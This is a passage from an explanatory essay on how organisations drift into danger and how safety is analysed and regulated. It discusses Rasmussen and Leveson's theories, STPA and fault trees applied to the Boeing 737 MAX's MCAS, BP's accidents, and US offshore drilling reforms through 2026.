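Vaughan explains how people come to accept a known anomaly. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen wanted to explain why everyday work moves towards danger. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured all the ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

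Managers try to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move practice towards the safety boundary, because people constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or trouble. They soon notice if they are losing money or exhausting themselves, but they may not discover the safety boundary until they have crossed it. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but the pressures to reduce costs and workload are constant.

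Rasmussen's main example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries carried excess loads, and the ship sometimes took too many passengers. The company had also moved the ship to a route with a different berth and a tight timetable, so the crew changed how they docked. Each change made sense to the people responsible for it, but none of them could see how much the ship's safety depended on other departments' decisions.

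Rasmussen also doubted that broken rules explain much. Workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can stage a strike by following every rule. An investigator will therefore be able to find somebody who broke a rule after any accident. Organisations can also drift towards danger while obeying their rules, as well as by ignoring them. Vaughan thought NASA's managers had followed their launch rules. They waived the O-ring constraint through a formal procedure.

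Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, developed Rasmussen's idea into a theory of how organisations drift into failure. As Barkett and colleagues summarise it, each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing gradually gave a flight-control program more power over the aircraft, let it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. A regulator might have stopped this, but Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator.

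### BP's low injury rate

BP told the public in 2009 that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling set this claim beside the company's major accidents.

- In 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam main and a refinery fire within two weeks. The British safety regulator found that managers had not caught the site's declining performance early enough.
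- In 2003, a corroded gas pipe burst on the Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea. It was a windy day and nothing ignited the gas.
- In 2005, an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170.
- In 2006, a poorly maintained pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil, and the leak went unnoticed for up to five days.

BP's injury rates could fall while accidents like these still happened, because injuries and these accidents have different causes. *Occupational safety* is the prevention of injuries such as falls and sprains, using measures such as handrails and gloves. Those measures don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. That requires *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and hazardous releases.

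Major accidents are also much rarer than minor injuries, so a change in their risk takes far longer to show in the figures. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a major explosion once in 50 years. If better footwear and training halve the injuries, managers will see it in the figures within a year. If neglected maintenance makes an explosion five times as likely, they will see no explosion in about nine years out of ten. A company that rewards managers for low injury rates therefore reduces injuries but learns almost nothing about the risk of an explosion.

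The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety instead of process safety before the Texas City explosion. An independent panel under former Secretary of State James Baker made a similar criticism in 2007, adding that BP had missed the chance to learn from Grangemouth and that its accident investigations did not identify systemic causes. By the end of 2009, a monitor found that BP's American refineries had met nearly all that year's targets for carrying out the panel's recommendations, though much work remained. BP's offshore safety record in the Gulf of Mexico was reportedly excellent.

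The four serious events in six years show that BP had received specific warnings about process safety well before it drilled the Macondo well. They are weaker evidence that BP was unusually unsafe, because it was a very large company. Comparing its accident rate with its rivals' would be a better test.

### Which account fits Macondo?

The amoral calculator account fits some of BP's earlier decisions quite well. In 2002, it considered removing the outdated equipment that later caused the Texas City explosion. The equipment had already suffered several serious releases, but BP kept it, partly because of cost. BP also set targets for 25 per cent budget cuts in 1999 and again in 2005, when much of the refinery was in disrepair. Managers may not have expected anyone to die, but they knew that the equipment was a problem and that replacing it would cost money.

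The account fits Macondo less well. Most of the risky decisions there saved time, but the National Commission concluded that the people making them had not fully appreciated the risks. The men who misread the pressure test were on the rig themselves, so their own lives were in danger. The e-mail about the centralizers, whose author predicted that BP would "probably be fine", comes closest to a knowing gamble. But he was thinking about the quality of the cement job, and there is no sign that he was weighing up lives.

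Rasmussen's model better fits what happened at the well. Different people chose the casing, the cement and the order of the abandonment steps, and each choice solved a local problem of time, cost or the risk of cracking the rock. Oberon Houston, an engineer who had been on Forties Alpha when the pipe burst, described BP similarly. "No one's ever asked to cut corners or take a risk," he told the Commission, but he added that it often ended up like that.

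Vaughan's theory explains less about the design of this well, because normalisation takes repetition and several of the decisions, such as the choice of spacer, were new. It explains more about industry-wide habits, such as counting an open blowout preventer as a barrier. It also helps explain the pressure test, where the crew, like the managers on the Challenger call, wanted proof that something was wrong.

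A survey of Transocean's crews just before the blowout suggests that few of them thought they were taking big risks. The reviewers rated the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management, but warned that front-line crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not. Some hazards might also have gone unreported, since 46 per cent of the crew members who responded thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

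### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

Nearly all this evidence comes from organisations that had a disaster. Rasmussen drew on the official inquiries into Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1974 Flixborough explosion in England. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the same diagnosis to AI companies, concede that their cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

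Perrow made a similar complaint about accident investigations, and a made-up example shows how they can mislead. Suppose that 80 out of 100 chemical plants have drifted from their original standards and 20 have not. Over ten years, one in 20 plants in each group has a major accident, which makes four accidents at plants that drifted and one at a plant that didn't. Investigators will find drift in four of the five cases and may well blame it, although in this example it made no difference. They could discover their mistake only by also inspecting the 95 plants that had no major accident.

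The review by Sedlar and colleagues does not solve this problem. They searched four databases and kept 33 papers on the normalisation of deviance or of risk. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine were about energy and process industries, and the rest covered aviation, rail, firefighting, food processing or no particular industry. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector. But most of the papers were conceptual articles or studies of past accidents, and the reviewers found them by searching for the concept's name. One person coded all the papers, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The review is good evidence that researchers in many fields find the idea useful, but it can't show how common drift is or how often it leads to an accident.

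Researchers counted the anomalies that NASA reported on each shuttle mission and found that the number fell over time before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. They suspected that staff had stopped reporting familiar problems. The count could also have fallen because NASA was fixing problems, although it clearly had not fixed the O-rings or the foam.

Engineers often start with cautious limits, and they are usually right to loosen them as they learn. Loosening them is a mistake when all they have learned is that the last attempt succeeded. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that NASA's engineers had understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam, but never why. Somebody could have asked why before either accident. Rasmussen proposes a similar remedy in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, which is to give the people running a system visible indicators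 of where safe conditions end.

NASA still recognised danger when the link to a disaster was obvious. It stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and over cracks in a part of the shuttle's strut assemblies, because everyone could see how those faults might destroy the vehicle. But its engineers had no clear picture of what foam could do to a wing, and NASA had never tested this before Columbia's last flight.

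## How can an accident happen when every part works as designed?

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in December 1999, probably because its software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the engines would stop. But unfolding the legs during the descent also jolted the sensors, and the software treated the signal as a landing.

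Every part of the lander did what its specification required. Such false signals were normal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) suggests this was because nobody expected the software to be running at that point, but the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that accidents like this become more likely as systems grow more complex, and that theories that blame broken parts cannot explain them.

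### Safety as a matter of control

In Leveson's theory, a *controller* (a person or a program) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller needs a *process model*, a picture of the process's state and how it will respond, to choose an action. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong. For example, a thermostat beside a radiator detects warm air and turns off the heating while the rest of the house stays cold. The thermostat and the boiler both work as designed, so more reliable ones would not help.

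*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The operators at Three Mile Island could not observe how much water covered the core. The crew at Macondo could observe the pressure but kept working from the wrong model, in which the well was sealed.

Leveson applies the same idea to organisations. Managers control engineers through budgets, rules and deadlines, and receive reports in return. A regulator controls a company in much the same way. The shuttle managers who believed that foam was only a maintenance problem had a wrong process model, just as the lander's software did.

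In Leveson's theory, an accident means that nobody and nothing enforced a *safety constraint*, such as "the engines must run until the lander is on the ground". Almost any accident fits this description in hindsight, so the theory, like Perrow's, is hard to refute. The fairest test is whether it helps engineers find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

### Why Leveson rejects both older theories

Leveson's main criticism of Perrow and the high-reliability researchers is that they confuse reliability with safety. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce its chemicals reliably while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that is never built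 is safe but produces nothing.

Perrow's system accidents begin with several failures, but nothing in the Mars lander failed. Leveson and colleagues agree with him that backups can make a system more dangerous, but they also consider backups one of the least effective safety measures. Engineers can often remove the hazard instead, by using a harmless material or fitting connectors that only go together the right way. Such a connector might have prevented the miswiring of the valve in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

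They also object that Perrow judged whole industries, although engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled each design will be. They cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous forms of manufacturing, an industry Perrow had ranked low, but chemical plants are a poor example because his chart already puts them in the most dangerous corner.

Their criticism of the high-reliability school is partly about definitions, because the Berkeley researchers called an organisation reliable only if it had few serious accidents. Their better objection is that those organisations were unusual, in that they understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly and seldom had to trade safety against other goals. A sailor can almost always stop a landing on an aircraft carrier safely, because there is little other traffic. But a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may come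 dangerously close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and can't tell from the cockpit whether this will happen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. This tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Raising the nose increases the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the *stabiliser*, the small horizontal wing on the tail.

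Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when the angle of attack and g-force were both high. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect in slow flight. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so without the g-force condition a single false reading could activate it.

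The new limit applied to each activation, not to the total. When a pilot corrected the stabiliser with the switches on the control column, MCAS paused for five seconds and could then move the stabiliser another 2.5 degrees.

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop an unwanted nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the column. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made it override this safeguard. According to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on a specialist aviation blog, Boeing should therefore have given an MCAS malfunction a more serious hazard rating.

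Pilots knew none of this because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. Boeing had also promised airlines that crews qualified on the previous 737 would not need simulator training. A warning that the two vanes disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) quotes the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who found "limitations in FAA's guidance and processes" that affected the certification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) blames business pressure and says Boeing presented MCAS's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence, although the MAX version had important differences. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its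 pilots had misled the FAA's training-requirements group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The vane supplying MCAS read about 21 degrees too high, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

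Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Boeing had by then told pilots to counter MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, and the crew did so. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

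The US congressman Sam Graves said American-trained pilots could have handled both emergencies. Recovery was possible, since another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash, cut the power and landed safely. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and their success does not show that Boeing could count on every crew to do the same.

The 737 MAX crashes are a less clear example than the Mars lander, because a vane gave false readings on both flights. But MCAS worked as Boeing had specified, and one bad sensor should not be able to bring down an airliner.

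### Working through STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns Leveson's theory into a four-step procedure. Analysts name the losses and hazards, model the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each one could happen. Here is a short analysis of MCAS, which hindsight makes much easier.

The losses are deaths, injuries and the destruction of the aircraft. Two hazards could lead to them. The aircraft may stall because its angle of attack is too high, or the stabiliser may push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter. MCAS reduces the risk of a stall but can cause a dive.

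The control structure has four levels. The FAA controls Boeing through rules and approvals, and relies on Boeing for much of its information. Boeing influences pilots through manuals and training, and receives incident reports. The pilots control the aircraft through the column and switches, with feedback from the instruments and the feel of the controls. MCAS controls the stabiliser's motor, and its main feedback is the reading from one vane. The pilots and MCAS move the same stabiliser, but the pilots have no display showing what MCAS is doing, and their corrections only pause MCAS.

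*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) describes four standard ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command to push the nose down.

| Type | Unsafe action by MCAS | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does nothing although the aircraft is close to a stall | Stall |
| Given when unsafe | Pushes the nose down at a normal angle of attack | Dive |
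| Given too early or too late | Pushes again five seconds after the pilots' correction, before they know what moved the stabiliser | Dive |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Keeps moving the stabiliser after the nose has come down far enough | Dive |

The pilots can also act unsafely, by leaving the power on while MCAS keeps pushing the nose down or by restoring it too early. Analysts then ask why a controller might do any of these things. Each answer is a causal scenario and suggests a requirement:

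- A vane sticks at a high reading, and MCAS has nothing to compare it with. MCAS should check both vanes and stay off if they disagree.
- The pilots correct the stabiliser, and MCAS starts again with its full authority. The limit should apply to the total movement.
- The movement stops and starts while several other warnings sound. The pilots have never heard of MCAS, so they do not cut the power. Boeing should tell them about it and train them to respond.
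- A pilot pulls back on the column, which would have stopped the movement on an older 737. MCAS should never push harder than a pilot can counter with the column.
- Boeing gives MCAS more authority but keeps its old assumptions about how pilots will react. It should repeat the analysis after such a change.

Boeing's revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares readings from the two vanes, activates only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

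### The same system as a fault tree

A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. Under an OR gate, any one of the failures is enough, so their probabilities roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the failures must happen together, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

Suppose a vane gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and a fleet flies a million hours a year. With one vane, MCAS activates falsely about ten times a year. If MCAS required two independent vanes to be wrong in the same hour, it would activate falsely once in 10 billion hours, or once in 10,000 years. A fault tree is therefore very good at finding a single weak sensor.

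But these are only false activations, and the number of crashes depends on how often the pilots cope. This fleet has one crash in a century if 999 crews in 1,000 cope, and one a year if only nine in ten do. The choice between one vane and two therefore depends on an estimate of how crews will behave, which a fault tree needs as an input but does not provide.

*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) shows parts of two fault trees for the 737 MAX. In one, an AND gate requires both a runaway stabiliser and a failure of the column cutoff to stop it. With MCAS, the cutoff didn't have to fail, because Boeing had designed MCAS to override it. An entry for bad inputs causing an undetectable false MCAS signal has a probability below one in a billion. The other tree includes false readings from the left vane, but as a cause of misleading airspeed and altitude data.

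The documented assumption was that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the usual procedure. Rose argues that this assumption concealed another, that a false MCAS activation would always be continuous. The pilots' checklist described movement that "occurs continuously", but MCAS stopped after moving the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, or when the pilots intervened, and then began again.

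Boeing used its assumptions about pilots to decide how severe a malfunction would be, and that severity determined how much protection the design needed. This is how reliance on a single sensor "met all certification requirements", in the words of the Lion Air accident report. STPA would have prompted analysts to ask what the pilots would believe at each moment. An analyst drawing a fault tree could have asked the same question, but the method did not require it.

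### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. In some cases, they write, analysts who had not been told about an accident found its cause only with STPA. Blind tests like these are the right kind of evidence, but Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and for details their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

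*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored study of the method. About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods. They then compared both sets of results with safety problems that had emerged in service and that neither group had known about. The participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. All said STPA added something to current practice, and most thought it would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably.

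The comparison with hidden problems was well designed, but its quantitative results are survey answers rather than counts of the hazards each method found or missed. The causes of the 737 MAX crashes were well known by then, and some participants answered the question about them after missing part of the discussion. One of the two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Rose's MIT thesis (published under the name Lopes Rose) found that STPA could help fill gaps in the standard methods. However, it also worked backwards from known crashes, and Leveson supervised it. A stronger trial would give several independent teams the same unfinished design, assign them different methods, and count both the real problems and the false leads.

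Critics object that STPA gives no probabilities. An engineer with 200 scenarios and the money to fix 50 needs some way to choose, and aviation regulators set numerical targets. Leveson replies that software and people do not fail at random, so probabilities can mislead. The handbook cites an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunctions are a good argument against trusting the estimate, but they also exposed the error quickly, and it is harder to discover that a list of scenarios is incomplete.

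STPA also depends heavily on the analyst. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck and offers a more formal way to build scenarios and look for gaps. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs a facilitator, usually with years of experience, and has limited success without one. They also found that the FAA lacked the experience and guidance to review an STPA that a manufacturer submitted. Fault trees depend on the analyst too, since analysts can't calculate the probability of a branch they have left out.

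### Software built far from its users

Engineers can question their assumptions about users only if they know how people will use the system. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that military software contributes to accidents because its developers hear too little from users, and too late. He blames the *waterfall* process, in which contractors complete the requirements, design and programming in turn before users test the result. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding examines three accidents and one success.

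In July 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had asked for such an indicator and ended up "literally screaming at my boss". The Navy's investigation report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

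During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The system had already had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones in training, but nobody had fixed the problem. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls made it easy to lose track of which station was steering the ship. Crew members had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and in a later survey, sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

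In the successful case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force planned flights with software that its own developers had built in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the surge in flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

Ding's evidence persuasively explains how these flaws survived. In each accident, users or engineers had noticed a problem that the developers could have corrected earlier. The evidence cannot show how much more dangerous waterfall development is, because the Pentagon used the method widely and probably built many safe systems with it too. The success of the Kabul operation is weak evidence about rare accidents because the operation lasted only 17 days. Ding also doubts that constant updating would suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

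## What did regulators change after the spill, and did it make drilling safer?

In 2010 a single agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated their safety. The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 after congressional hearings about inefficiency, according to the department's 2026 order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. Combining these jobs gave MMS a conflict of interest, because strict oversight could delay the drilling that brought in revenue.

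MMS also lacked expertise. The National Commission reported that almost half of MMS inspectors thought they had not had enough training. MMS had no rule for how to run or interpret a negative-pressure test, the check that the crew at Macondo misread. The agency also approved BP's plan to set the backup plug unusually deep.

The agency is better known for its scandals. The Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) summarises a 2008 report by the department's inspector general, which found that employees had taken gifts and steered contracts to favoured clients. Those employees sold oil that the government received as royalties, and did not inspect rigs. A second report, in May 2010, was more relevant to safety because it described an inspector in Louisiana who had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

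The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), part of an expert committee's review of the reforms, found "no compelling evidence" that MMS had acted inappropriately in its oversight. That seems generous given the Louisiana inspector, and MMS was certainly weak. For years it urged companies to adopt formal safety management systems but left them voluntary, and many companies never fully adopted them.

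### Rules or a safety case

MMS relied mainly on *prescriptive* rules, which specify what a company must do so that an inspector can check whether it has done it. Such rules are clear and fairly easy to enforce, but they can go out of date, and a company may treat compliance as proof of safety. The cement at Macondo failed even though it met the federal minimum height.

Britain and several other countries instead require a company operating offshore to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, the company identifies the major accidents that could happen on its installation, explains how it will control each danger, and shows that the remaining risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), challenges the argument and later inspects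 the installation against it. HSE "accepts" a safety case but does not "approve" it, so that responsibility stays with the company.

Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a stronger fire wall would cost $2 million and prevent harm worth $1 million. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, like the one American law applies to offshore safety technology, the company would not have to build the wall. Under ALARP it probably would, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. HSE seldom needs such calculations, because it expects companies to follow recognised good practice or show that their alternative is at least as effective. It uses numerical estimates mainly for new technology.

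Safety cases require a capable regulator. In Britain, according to the National Academies, at least 12 specialists may spend several months reviewing one safety case, and the inspections that follow last several days. American inspections usually take a few hours or a day and concentrate on equipment.

### Piper Alpha

Britain adopted this system offshore after the fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988, workers removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The other pump stopped that evening. The night shift did not know about the missing valve, because staff kept the permit for that job separate from the permit for the pump. They started the pump with the missing valve, and gas leaked past the plate and exploded.

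The explosion damaged the control room and destroyed the power and alarm systems, according to gCaptain's *The Evolution of Offshore Emergency Response* (2026). The platform's fire walls could not withstand a blast, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the pipelines that fed the fire. Many of the men waited in the living quarters for an evacuation order that never came. The disaster killed 167 people, two of them rescuers.

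A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster and missed the faults in its permit system. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called the inspections superficial. His 1990 report recommended safety cases and the transfer of responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. The government accepted both proposals, so two decades before Macondo, Britain had dealt with a conflict of interest like the one at MMS.

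### How a safety case can become paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire protection.

The Nimrod fleet already had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared to find dangers of this kind. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that BAE Systems had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. The company therefore treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. It left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and neither the Ministry of Defence nor the ministry's independent adviser stopped it.

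Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases". The name matters because someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe may stop looking for hazards once the argument seems complete. The men who ran the pressure test at Macondo made a similar mistake.

The offshore record does not show which system works better. The National Commission found that deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones from 2004 to 2009. But the death rate mostly reflects occupational safety and is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Transocean's near miss in December 2009 happened in British waters, under the safety case regime.

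The United States has also used a similar method. Since 1995, companies have had to submit plans justifying their systems for producing oil in deep water, because the regulator had no standards for them. By 2013, the regulator had approved 1,271 plans for 410 projects, with one death and no significant spill. The National Academies consider this a great success, but the plans cover production, and Macondo blew out before production began.

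### What the United States changed

The National Commission recommended something like the North Sea safety case, and some in the industry agreed, including a senior Shell executive. The Interior Department chose to add to its existing system instead.

Some of the first and most direct changes came in October 2010, as a temporary ban on deepwater drilling ended. The regulator made the negative-pressure test compulsory for deepwater wells and required companies to submit their procedure and criteria for success in advance. Companies also had to test the deadman, the automatic system whose wiring faults went undetected on the Deepwater Horizon. The advance criteria would have been very relevant on the night of the blowout, since a reading of 1,400 psi is harder to explain away when the plan already defines it as a failure.

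The department broke up MMS in stages. It moved royalty collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled safety.

It also required companies to run safety and environmental management systems, under which they must analyse hazards, control changes to their plans, train staff and submit to regular audits. The committee called this potentially the most significant reform. BSEE required auditors from outside the company, although an earlier National Academies committee had preferred trained employees because it thought managers would then be more likely to act on the results. BSEE's choice looks sensible after the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane for which company employees did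 much of the regulator's checking.

However, BSEE can require these systems only of the company that operates the well, whereas North Sea regulators can regulate contractors directly. Contractors do at least 80 per cent of the work offshore, and they did most of it at Macondo. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) therefore lists the relationship between operators and contractors as a continuing concern.

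BSEE's main technical reform was the *well-control rule* of 2016, which it has revised under each president since.

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Stricter requirements for blowout preventers, well design, cementing and monitoring, and a minimum drilling margin |
| 2019 | More room for exceptions to the drilling margin and to real-time monitoring |
| 2023 | Failure reports go to BSEE as well as to an outside data collector, and investigations must start within 90 days |
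| 2026 (proposed) | Investigations may start after 120 days, and companies show the credentials of outside inspectors only on request |

The 2016 rule normally required a drilling margin of half a pound per gallon, more than twice what BP had left at the bottom of Macondo. Companies complained that a single figure did not suit every well. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline by Harvard's environmental law programme, cites reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers by the 2019 revision. Environmental groups sued over that revision.

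BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) described the 2019 changes as removing unnecessary burdens. Four years later, under another president, the Interior Department said the changes had "weakened certain safety provisions". The National Academies committee thought the important reforms had survived, which is probably right because the 2019 rule left most of the 2016 text unchanged. But there were so many exceptions that it is hard to know how strict the rule was in practice.

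The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, which shares data and guidance among its members. Membership is voluntary, and members account for about 60 per cent of production in federal waters. Companies also formed two organisations that keep equipment ready to cap a runaway deepwater well, and a company needs access to such equipment to get a drilling permit. This should prevent another 87-day spill, but it would not have saved the eleven men who died on the Deepwater Horizon, because the equipment is used only after a well is out of control.

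### What BP paid

In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including 11 of felony manslaughter, and to pay $4 billion. In 2014 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found that BP had been grossly negligent and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. BP then settled the civil claims of the federal government and the Gulf states for $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion penalty under the Clean Water Act. By 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion.

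Nobody went to prison. Prosecutors charged the two well site leaders, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence.

BP's bill was thousands of times larger than the $7 million to $10 million it had expected to save with the long string. A bill that size should have given every large oil company a strong reason to avoid another Macondo, but a penalty deters people only if they believe they are taking a risk, and the men who accepted the pressure test thought the well was sealed. The threat is also weaker for a small company that would go bankrupt long before it paid for a spill this size.

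### The regulator in 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order that merged BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. One director again oversees both leasing and safety, but royalty collection remains separate, so the merger does not fully recreate MMS. The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management and computer systems. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, told the Associated Press that a single agency would mean closer coordination and fewer delays.

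Two senior Democrats in Congress, Martin Heinrich and Jared Huffman, asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the plan. In a letter quoted in EIN Presswire's *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*, they warned that the department was cutting staff while taking on new work such as leasing the seabed for minerals. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who investigated the regulator after the spill have also warned that the merger could harm safety.

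Burgum's order attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to "operational failures by companies and operators" rather than to the organisation of MMS. The investigations only partly support this. The National Commission blamed the companies' management, but also warned that such a disaster might recur without reform of government policy. The department's better argument is that the committee found no compelling evidence of improper oversight. Much now depends on whether safety staff can still overrule colleagues who want to lease and drill. The order gives the new director nine months to establish clear lines of authority for safety enforcement.

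Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, reported in August that the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was leaving for Halliburton, the company that had cemented the Macondo well. Ties like this made people distrust MMS, though the move is not evidence of misconduct.

The 2023 version of the well-control rule appears to still be in force, since BSEE has apparently not completed the revision it proposed in February. The proposal would save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years, according to an estimate in the Federal Register (2026), which suggests that the changes are small. The most important may be the end of automatic checks on the credentials of outside inspectors. The Interior Department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* says there will be "No Regulatory Rollbacks", but this covers only the merger. gCaptain's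 *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama Era Arctic Drilling Rules* reports that in August the department separately proposed changes to its Arctic drilling rules, including those on relief rigs and containment equipment.

### Is drilling safer?

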